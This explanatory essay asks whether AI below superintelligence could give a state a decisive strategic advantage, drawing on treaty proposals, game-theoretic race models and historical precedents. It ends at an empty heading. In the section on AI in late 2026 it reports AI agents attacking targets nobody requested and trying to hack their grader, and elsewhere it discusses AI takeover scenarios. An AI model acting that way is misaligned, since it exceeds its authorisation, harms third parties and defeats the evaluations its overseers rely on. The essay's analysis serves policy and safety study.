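# Whether AI below superintelligence can still give a decisive strategic advantage

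## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what would a ceiling on AI forbid?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could dictate the future to everyone else. The idea has since entered foreign policy debates, where some American writers use it, or something close to it, to argue that the United States must reach the most advanced AI before China does. Others want rival states to agree on a capability ceiling, which would forbid AI systems above a certain level of capability and allow those below it. They argue in part that without superintelligence there would be no decisive advantage to race for. That holds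 only if AI below the ceiling cannot provide such an advantage by itself. Judging whether it can requires clear definitions, because people mean quite different things by both "decisive" and "superintelligence".

### From world domination to military superiority

Bostrom set a very high bar for a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of his chapter for an online reading group, pairs the term with his "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A decisive strategic advantage is what a project would need to become a singleton. Winning a war or being able to wreck a rival would not be enough. Under the definition in the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe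 from any existing or future attack. The requirement also changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

For Bostrom, a decisive strategic advantage depended mainly on the gap between the leading project and the next one. If the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence is fast and accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, thought this unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread to everyone, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A superpower would need a far smaller jump, because it begins with a large share of the world economy.

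Later writers used the word "decisive" for lesser advantages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He stresses that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a result like that. But the coalition did not go on to govern Iraq, let alone the world. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner makes the much bolder claim that the lead from superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could fire. He does not separate the two claims, and the Gulf War does little to support the second.

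Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a still weaker advantage in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. The lead might be only temporary, though he hoped the coalition could turn it into a "durable advantage". In his scenario, the coalition's adversaries decide that competing is not worth it, without being conquered. A ceiling on AI might rule out the advantage Bostrom described but still allow the one Amodei described.

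### Four grades of advantage

Since one phrase now covers all of this, it helps to sort advantages into four grades, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. A useful edge. AI makes the leader richer or its forces more effective, but rivals can still resist it, bargain with it and hope to catch up.
2. The power to coerce weaker states. The leader can impose its will on countries that lack nuclear weapons and strong allies. Other major powers remain out of its reach.
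3. Subnuclear dominance. The leader can subdue even major rivals, by means that leave their nuclear deterrents working. The term comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure.
4. Strategic monopoly. The leader's dominance is so complete that a rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that expose submarines at sea, AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

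Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage belongs in the fourth grade, at least while several states hold nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy the would-be ruler's cities is not yet under anyone's rule. Govind Pimpale similarly argues in the post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the threat of retaliation will deter an actor from using a new capability unless that capability breaks the victim's ability or will to strike back, or makes the retaliation bearable.

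A government with the third grade of advantage, such as the ability to shut down a rival's power grid and ports at will, would get its way in most disputes. The rival would still have one terrible option left, and how far the leader could push would depend on whether anyone believed the rival would take it. This falls well short of world domination, but it may be enough to persuade a government to race.

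### Having an advantage and using it

Bostrom distinguished between having an advantage and being willing to use it. The standard example is the American monopoly on the atom bomb between 1945 and 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on his chapter, describes serious discussion at the time of threatening the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike, and launching one if necessary, before it could build its own bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported the idea at times, but the United States never carried it out. The article gives three reasons why human powers hold back. States rarely risk everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, coalitions worry about splits in their own ranks, and bombing some twenty Soviet cities would have done immense human and moral harm. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent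 machine acting for itself would face fewer of these restraints than a government does.

Pimpale would include political will in the definition. He argues that a weapon can hardly count as decisive if its owner would never use it, even in retaliation. His example is an engineered plague that spares only a chosen few, which might suit a terrorist group but which no democracy could contemplate using. Under his definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. This test is easier to meet than Bostrom's in one respect, since the winner need not govern anybody.

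He is right that will affects what happens in the end. But will and ability are better kept separate when judging a ceiling, because a rival can estimate what the leader is able to do but can only guess what the next government in Washington or Beijing will want. Will also depends on how much effort and harm coercion involves. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Most of the restraints of the 1940s would no longer apply. If AI makes coercion easier and less destructive, states will probably become more willing to use it as well as more able to.

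### Levels of AI, and numbers of AIs

Three levels of AI matter here. Human-level AI can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person, and its owner can copy it and run it fast. Mildly superhuman AI beats the best people in many fields but falls short of superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The borders between these levels are not sharp. Amodei's "powerful AI" is a good example of the middle level. His definition, repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Much of what makes this system formidable is the number and speed of its copies rather than how intelligent each one is. He expects the computers that train it to be able to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100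 times human speed.

As a rough estimate, one million AI copies running at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of the week would put in as many working hours as 42 million people who each work about 40. At a hundred times human speed, the figure would be 420 million, without any copy becoming smarter. This estimate is generous to AI because, as Amodei notes, the physical world may slow the copies down. Running them faster doesn't shorten a metal fatigue test or a drug trial.

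Two states with the same model can differ enormously in what they get out of it. One may own ten times as many chips, run its copies faster, or use them in every factory and ministry while the other is still running pilot projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them, but a ceiling would limit only capability.

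Whether AI gives a decisive advantage also depends on who controls it. Grace pointed out that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled the copies. A state gains an advantage over others only from AI that it can direct or deny to them.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The best current systems do not fit any single level. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. By the end of the year AI was far above human level in mathematics. Its other abilities are uneven, and it lacks dependability, among other things. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to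 hack into the program that was grading them. The agents were skilled hackers but too unreliable for a general to trust with an operation.

Amodei also reports that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. "Below superintelligence" therefore covers a very wide range, from today's lopsided systems to millions of tireless copies of something better than a Nobel laureate.

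Official language has obscured the range. President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence" at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Days later, the White House announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Under that usage, an ordinary chatbot counts as superintelligence, so a promise to limit superintelligence could refer to almost any limit on AI.

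### What the ceiling proposals forbid and allow

Early proposals did not distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) used both terms for one dangerous kind of technology and proposed a global moratorium that drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. "Compute" here means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI.

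The most detailed proposals now come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, puts similar terms into legal form and is published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

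Both texts measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. They ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and are monitored, while smaller runs need neither. The ban's threshold is low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run on a cluster that small would be very slow.

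Researchers could still find ways to get more out of the same compute under a cap on training, so the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods, new AI paradigms and more efficient AI chips. Although their title refers to superintelligence, Scher and colleagues want progress to stop well short of it, before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research. Such a system might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

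The treaty's definition of superintelligence doesn't fit neatly on that scale. It covers any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Amodei thinks his "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. If he is right, AI whose individual copies are only mildly superhuman might count as superintelligence under the treaty because there are so many of them.

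The draft treaty would still allow a considerable amount of AI activity. States could keep running their existing models and retrain them within a limit of 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's executive council could license larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The articles on chips require states to declare their chips and open them to inspection, but don't limit how many a state may own. Military use seems to be allowed too, since the annotations discuss how to keep inspectors from seeing military secrets held on the chips.

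Because existing models stay in use, the ceiling depends as much on when the treaty is signed as on the FLOP threshold. A treaty signed in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published, would have frozen AI at a far lower level than one signed a year later.

A different kind of limit would apply to the process of improving AI. Amodei argues that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "very carefully, if at all". He wants outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then common limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. These limits would slow progress but set no final level, so states that kept to them could still reach AI well above the best humans some years later.

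## Why might a ceiling take away the reason to race?

Supporters of a ceiling want one mainly because they doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence under control. But a ceiling works only if rival governments accept it and stick to it, so its supporters also need an argument about incentives. That argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States race to build advanced AI because the winner could dominate the others.
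2. Only superintelligence would allow such domination.
3. A ceiling rules superintelligence out.
4. Therefore a ceiling takes away the main reason to race.

Different writers supply different parts of this argument. It depends most on the claim that *only* superintelligence could give a decisive strategic advantage, which is also the part the fewest writers defend.

### Who holds each premise

The belief that the winner of an AI race could dominate is common, at least in the United States. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hold versions of it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports President Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over the work of improving AI,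 after which even a small lead would keep growing until the leader could design weapons that cheaply neutralise every rival's defences.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give two reasons why the prospect of domination matters to the motive to race. First, a race needs a finish line, and they point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Second, losing would be much less frightening without the prospect of domination, since the other countries could at least jointly hold out against the winner and might catch up in time. This is partly a matter of definition, because they accept that states would still compete for the ordinary benefits of AI but don't call that racing.

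The premise that only superintelligence would allow domination is harder to attribute to anyone. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would be *enough* to dominate, but the argument for a ceiling depends on the claim that nothing less would be enough, which doesn't follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They add that any AI strong enough to give a decisive strategic advantage could be the target of a race. Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without ever letting one actor prevail over all the rest. These adherents would therefore expect no decisive advantage from AI either below or above a ceiling.

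Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closest to the premise in *The Manhattan Trap*. They also support a ceiling, for practical reasons, in the form of a treaty that covers only projects to build frontier general-purpose systems. Inspectors can police a technology most easily when its military form looks different from its civilian form and when it isn't yet deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Otherwise the inspections reveal too many secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous, conspicuous data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on all AI would be infeasible, and they would leave military drones and AI for cyberwarfare to separate agreements. A ceiling is therefore practical largely because it doesn't restrict the AI that armies and industries already use.

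### When would superintelligence be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman wrote to criticise the idea of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman adopt this assumption without trying to prove it, and ask what would have to be true for it to hold.

They give two conditions. Superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

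The leap has to be rapid because an advantage is relative. If each improvement in AI adds a little military strength, rivals have time to start their own projects and keep rough parity. If they can see well in advance that another state's project will end in their subjugation, they can also threaten or attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman also consider a leader that pulls away through steady gains over many years. They think this is less likely because the losing states would see it coming and because the gains from gradual progress tend to spread across borders. They argue that if AI spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that leads in developing it would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage.

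This is the best available support for the second premise, but the premise needs stronger support. "Not necessarily" leaves room for exceptions, and Katzke and Futerman give one themselves. They say a state might gain an advantage by spreading AGI through its own economy, whether or not it developed AGI first. States would then still have a reason to race to deploy AI, even if they had lost a reason to race to invent it. Katzke and Futerman's conditions also describe only a strategic monopoly, and a government might well race for subnuclear dominance.

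### A race with nothing to win

MIRI makes a different argument against racing. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it describes AI development as "a race to suicide" and denies that there is any military dominance to win. MIRI argues that the builders of a superintelligence couldn't control it, however powerful it was, and would die along with everyone else. In its view, leaders who understood this would sign a treaty and help enforce it to save their own lives.

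MIRI concedes that leaders might see the odds differently. A government that believed AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try building it, even though MIRI thinks those odds are badly wrong.

If every leader came to share MIRI's view, fear of extinction would give states a strong reason not to race past the ceiling to superintelligence. But they could still race beneath it, to get the most out of the AI that the treaty allows. Fear of extinction would give them little reason to hold back in that race, since the signatories would presumably allow only AI that they thought they could control.

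### What level does an advantage need?

MIRI's own researchers have raised the main objection to the second premise. In their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider how an American national project to build advanced AI might end, and ask "What intelligence level is needed for this strategic advantage?" They leave this open, but suggest that AIs able to step straight into human jobs could give their developer a large economic advantage without becoming more capable, and that the developer might be able to convert this advantage into "stable control". They also ask whether cyberattacks, or propaganda and persuasion, might be enough.

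Barnett and Scher consider such a project highly dangerous and don't endorse it. They are interested in the question for safety reasons, since a government determined to dominate would be less likely to lose control of its AI if it aimed at one specific strategic capability and used the least intelligent systems that could achieve it. This is awkward for supporters of a ceiling, because a ceiling might still allow the kind of AI that such a government would want.

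This objection is still only a suggestion, though, because Barnett and Scher don't explain how a state would turn a larger economy into control over a rival with nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the agenda, they say one way a national project could fail is that even superintelligence might not break nuclear deterrence. The level of AI needed for a decisive advantage could be below superintelligence, or no level might be enough.

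The gap between rivals, which Bostrom stressed, may also matter more than how advanced either one's AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a ladder. A state with AI on rung 30 might have a decisive advantage over a rival on rung 15, but none over a rival on rung 29. If so, a ceiling would help by limiting how far ahead anyone can get. With a ceiling at rung 20, a state could lead by 15 rungs only if its rival were on rung 5 or below. But the ladder doesn't account for differences in how many chips each state has.

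### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows what a ceiling has to change to remove the reason to race. Two rival states each choose between holding back and making an all-out push for advantage in AI.

Suppose first that the rival holds back. A push then pays when

*pV* > *c* + *r*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *c* the cost of the push and *r* the expected harm from retaliation. With *c* = 10 and *r* = 20, the expected winnings must exceed 30.

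| Situation | *p* | *V* | Expected winnings (*pV*) | Gain from pushing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | +20 |
| Ceiling makes winning unlikely | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | −20 |
| Ceiling leaves a smaller, likelier prize | 0.6 | 60 | 36 | +6 |

Without a ceiling, a state can expect to gain by pushing ahead. If domination requires superintelligence, a ceiling might cut the chance of winning to one in ten. A state that pushed ahead anyway would then expect to lose 20, so the ceiling would take away its reason to race.

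The last row shows how a ceiling could fail to take away the reason to race. Suppose that AI below the ceiling can't deliver world domination but can deliver something worth 60, such as the power to shut down a rival's economy, and that the systems are familiar and dependable, so the push succeeds six times in ten. Pushing is then still worthwhile, even though the ceiling has cut the value of the prize by 40 per cent.

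Now suppose that the rival is already pushing. Matching it pays when

*qL* > *c*

where *q* is the chance of a serious loss from falling behind and *L* is the size of that loss. (Retaliation drops out, on the assumption that a state already pushing won't punish its rival for doing the same.) With *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 200, the expected loss is 20, twice the cost of matching. A government that had no wish to start a race would still join one.

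A ceiling that removes the temptation to race for victory may come nowhere near removing the fear of defeat. With *V* at 100, governments are tempted only if their chance of winning is above 30 per cent, but a chance of losing just above 5 per cent is enough to frighten them. A one-in-ten chance of either outcome would therefore frighten both governments without tempting them. The thresholds differ because defeat hurts more than victory helps in this example, and because joining a race carries a smaller penalty than starting one.

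Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government builds superintelligence only out of fear. The United States believes that building it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that abstaining carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will therefore build, even though it thinks it may be risking human extinction.

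### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Without a ceiling, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by pushing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither pushed. In the example, a state that pushes gains 20 if its rival holds back. If its rival pushes, the state loses 10 by pushing too, but would expect to lose 20 by holding back. So both push and lose 10 each, although neither would lose anything if both held back.

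Once winning becomes unlikely, the game changes to a trust dilemma. Pushing against a restrained rival now loses 20, so a state does best to hold back if its rival does, but still does best to push if its rival pushes. Mutual restraint and mutual pushing are both stable, and which one the states end up in depends on what each expects of the other. Inspections that show each side what the other is doing can therefore be enough to sustain restraint, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a promise to hold back doesn't work because each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

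Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma because of its dangers. They assign each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which fits their view that verification need not be close to perfect. But they score being left behind as barely worse than an open race. In the worked example, where winning is unlikely, the state needs to be more than one-third confident that its rival will hold back. If the loss from falling behind were five times as large, it would need to be about 82 per cent confident.

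Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, since the two options now tie when the rival holds back. But racing is still better when the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back does better to race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

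### Lowering the prize and the danger together

Danger can also hold states back, and a ceiling affects the danger as well as the prize. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

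(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, much like the trust dilemma, when the left side is smaller than *c*.

A smaller gap between *A* and *B* makes cooperation easier, which at first seems to favour a ceiling. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and find that the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe must be for pausing to serve a state's own interest. They also find that the pressure to race is strongest when the rivals are nearly level. That should worry supporters of a ceiling, because a follower that catches up beneath it would have a better chance of winning a race past it.

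However, a ceiling that keeps out the most dangerous AI also lowers the danger, *c*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *x* is 0.2, *A* − *B* is 100 and *c* is 50. The left side is 30, which is less than *c*, so mutual restraint is stable. Under the ceiling, the prize, *A* − *B*, falls to 40, but *c* falls to 5, because nobody is building anything that could kill everyone. The left side is now 12, which is more than 5, so the two countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. This race is much less deadly, and people might be very glad to have it in place of the other one, but both countries would still have a reason to race.

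Some danger would remain, because AI below the ceiling could still help terrorists or spread to reckless governments. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lists misuse and proliferation among the accumulating risks that could create conditions for cooperation.

A ceiling that held might also help by postponing the end of the race indefinitely. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose in every round whether to race or go slowly, until AGI arrives and ends the game. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any one round, the more the ordinary returns along the way matter. Cooperation can then last if both countries earn more by going slowly together than by racing together, and if each can detect cheating and punish it by speeding up.

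Two rival countries probably both benefit from agreeing to build missiles slowly, because both save money. The benefit is less clear for AI that also runs factories and hospitals. If both countries adopt it quickly, both may become richer, and then neither has much reason to agree to slow down, even if each worries about what the other will do with its new wealth.

These calculations all depend on governments' beliefs, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. They still expect that China could feel compelled to race if people come to believe there is a race. In the worked example, *q* is the worried government's own estimate. A ceiling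 will lower *q* only if that government is convinced that no rival could subdue it with the AI that remains legal.

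## Have short technological leads let one power dominate others before?

A government that keeps to a ceiling on AI capability may still worry that a rival will get a year or two ahead while staying under it. By itself, a lead that short has seldom let one major power subdue another. But if AI makes technology advance many times faster, a one-year lead might matter as much as a generation's lead used to. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in detail in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He later found a serious mistake in it, though parts of it still hold.

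### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo was answering people who expect a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves continuously and in many places at once. He accepted Paul Christiano's slogan that such a future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

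Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had an advantage of at least 400 Elo points over the whole world of 30 years earlier. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo thought Germany in 1939 would have had this advantage if the whole country had been sent back to 1910. His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could keep shooting down planes from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition.

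If progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of progress at the old rate, and if it is a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years (less than four months) is worth the same. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology, and that an AI project could lengthen its lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. It would then know more than any competitor, even if the rest of the world combined was discovering much more. It also wouldn't have to sell its secrets to survive, since rich backers will fund a promising project for years. His example was DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

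The historical step is weaker than it looks because the war it describes has no precedent. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the industrial powers conquered much of the world but kept one another in check, and that none of them got 30 years ahead of the rest. A new weapon could even wipe out its inventor's existing lead. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet obsolete along with everyone else's, and Germany had battleships of the same type in service by 1909.

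### Leaks and spies

Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo argued that a leader in an AI boom could keep its secrets better, because one AI project leaks far less than a whole economy, and those who smuggled British technology out had decades to do it. AI might speed up research 10 to 100 times, but leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they depend on people and institutions that still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atom bomb, and still took four years longer to build its own.

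Kokotajlo used the same argument in 2025, in an online exchange with the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson had argued that a country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but probably only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Kokotajlo thought technology would spread too slowly to matter. If China were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take a new Chinese product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected AI to replace the people who hold the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit.

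Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since copiers can get clues from the finished product. Kokotajlo had been imagining superintelligence on one side and unaided humans on the other. He agreed that if other countries had AI workforces as good as the leader's, technology might also spread almost 100 times faster.

This concession matters if AI capability has a ceiling. Once two states have reached it, the follower's engineers will have AI about as capable as the leader's, and they will probably soon understand the leader's inventions. The leaks-and-spies argument applies much better when the follower is still well below the ceiling, or has too few chips to put its AI to work on copying.

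### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"). He first restated it more carefully as three claims: a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, such leads are reasonably common, and a leader has a fair chance of keeping one for a few years. Together, these implied a fair chance that somebody gains a decisive advantage. He still believed the first two claims, but thought the third confused the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks with the time that the follower would need to catch up.

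Suppose, for example, that a follower makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is 300 discoveries, or three years, ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster for everyone, the follower can make those 300 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need to be 3,000 discoveries ahead. The faster pace does not turn the original lead into a 30-year one, because those 300 discoveries still equal only three years of progress at the old pace.

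Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the leader's head start in time likewise stays much the same. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of its acceleration comes from a source that helps both projects equally, like a wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years was in the twentieth century.

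He concluded that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of his original claim: the more widely progress is spread, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one, and that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change. By then he had become more interested in "points of no return" caused by AI than in outright domination.

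The flaw matters least for a state that makes nearly all its own progress. In 2025, Kokotajlo described such a state, a country well into an intelligence explosion (the fast, self-reinforcing process in which AI improves AI) while everyone else lagged behind. Such a country needs little foreign research. But if the ceiling held, the later stages of the explosion would not happen, and the leader would keep sharing much of its progress with everyone else.

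### Rivals close behind

Christiano makes the more basic objection that if progress is continuous, the leader's competitors will always be only slightly less advanced, and they can combine against it. A project that hoards its inventions also gives up the income from selling them, while its competitors spend their own sales income on more research and computers. In a comment on Grace's reading-group post, Christiano added that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's.

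Kokotajlo replied that a coalition to share AI research would be hard to form, because progress comes from small numbers of gifted people talking face to face. He added that a coalition that did succeed would be a larger project with a decisive advantage of its own. This is a reasonable answer about companies, but states don't need to share research to resist a leader. They can pool their armies, refuse to sell the leader essential machinery, or threaten war together.

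Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree less about states than about companies. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war handily. Christiano expects this to take less time as progress accelerates. A great power already has the money, army and industry that a company would have to acquire.

### The Spanish conquests

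In the conquest of the Americas, small forces with better technology defeated far larger populations. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell a little over two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that their technological advantage was real but modest, and that they owed their success as much to strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home.

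Local allies did most of the fighting. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an ambush, ruled through him for months, and then recruited some of his generals.

Scholars disagree about how much disease contributed to the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed an emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. In Mexico, it seems to have arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo argues that even an empire that had lost 90 per cent of its people would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Critics reply that such a loss also destroys a state's chain of command. They have a point, since an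 empire without leaders can't make much use of its remaining soldiers.

Kokotajlo's third case avoids this problem. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean without help from plague, usually with about a thousand men. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he didn't conquer the region's great empires. Kokotajlo has since read more of the history, and says in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

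These cases provide little evidence about short leads. Europeans had been using iron weapons for more than two thousand years when Cortés reached the Aztec Empire, which had none. The Aztecs had also never seen a horse or a gun, and had no experience of European diplomacy. The United States and China, by contrast, have studied each other's weapons and methods for decades. Cortés's conquest does show that an outsider can bring down a strong state by uniting its discontented subjects and neighbours. AI that is good at intelligence work and persuasion might help with this.

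### The Gulf War

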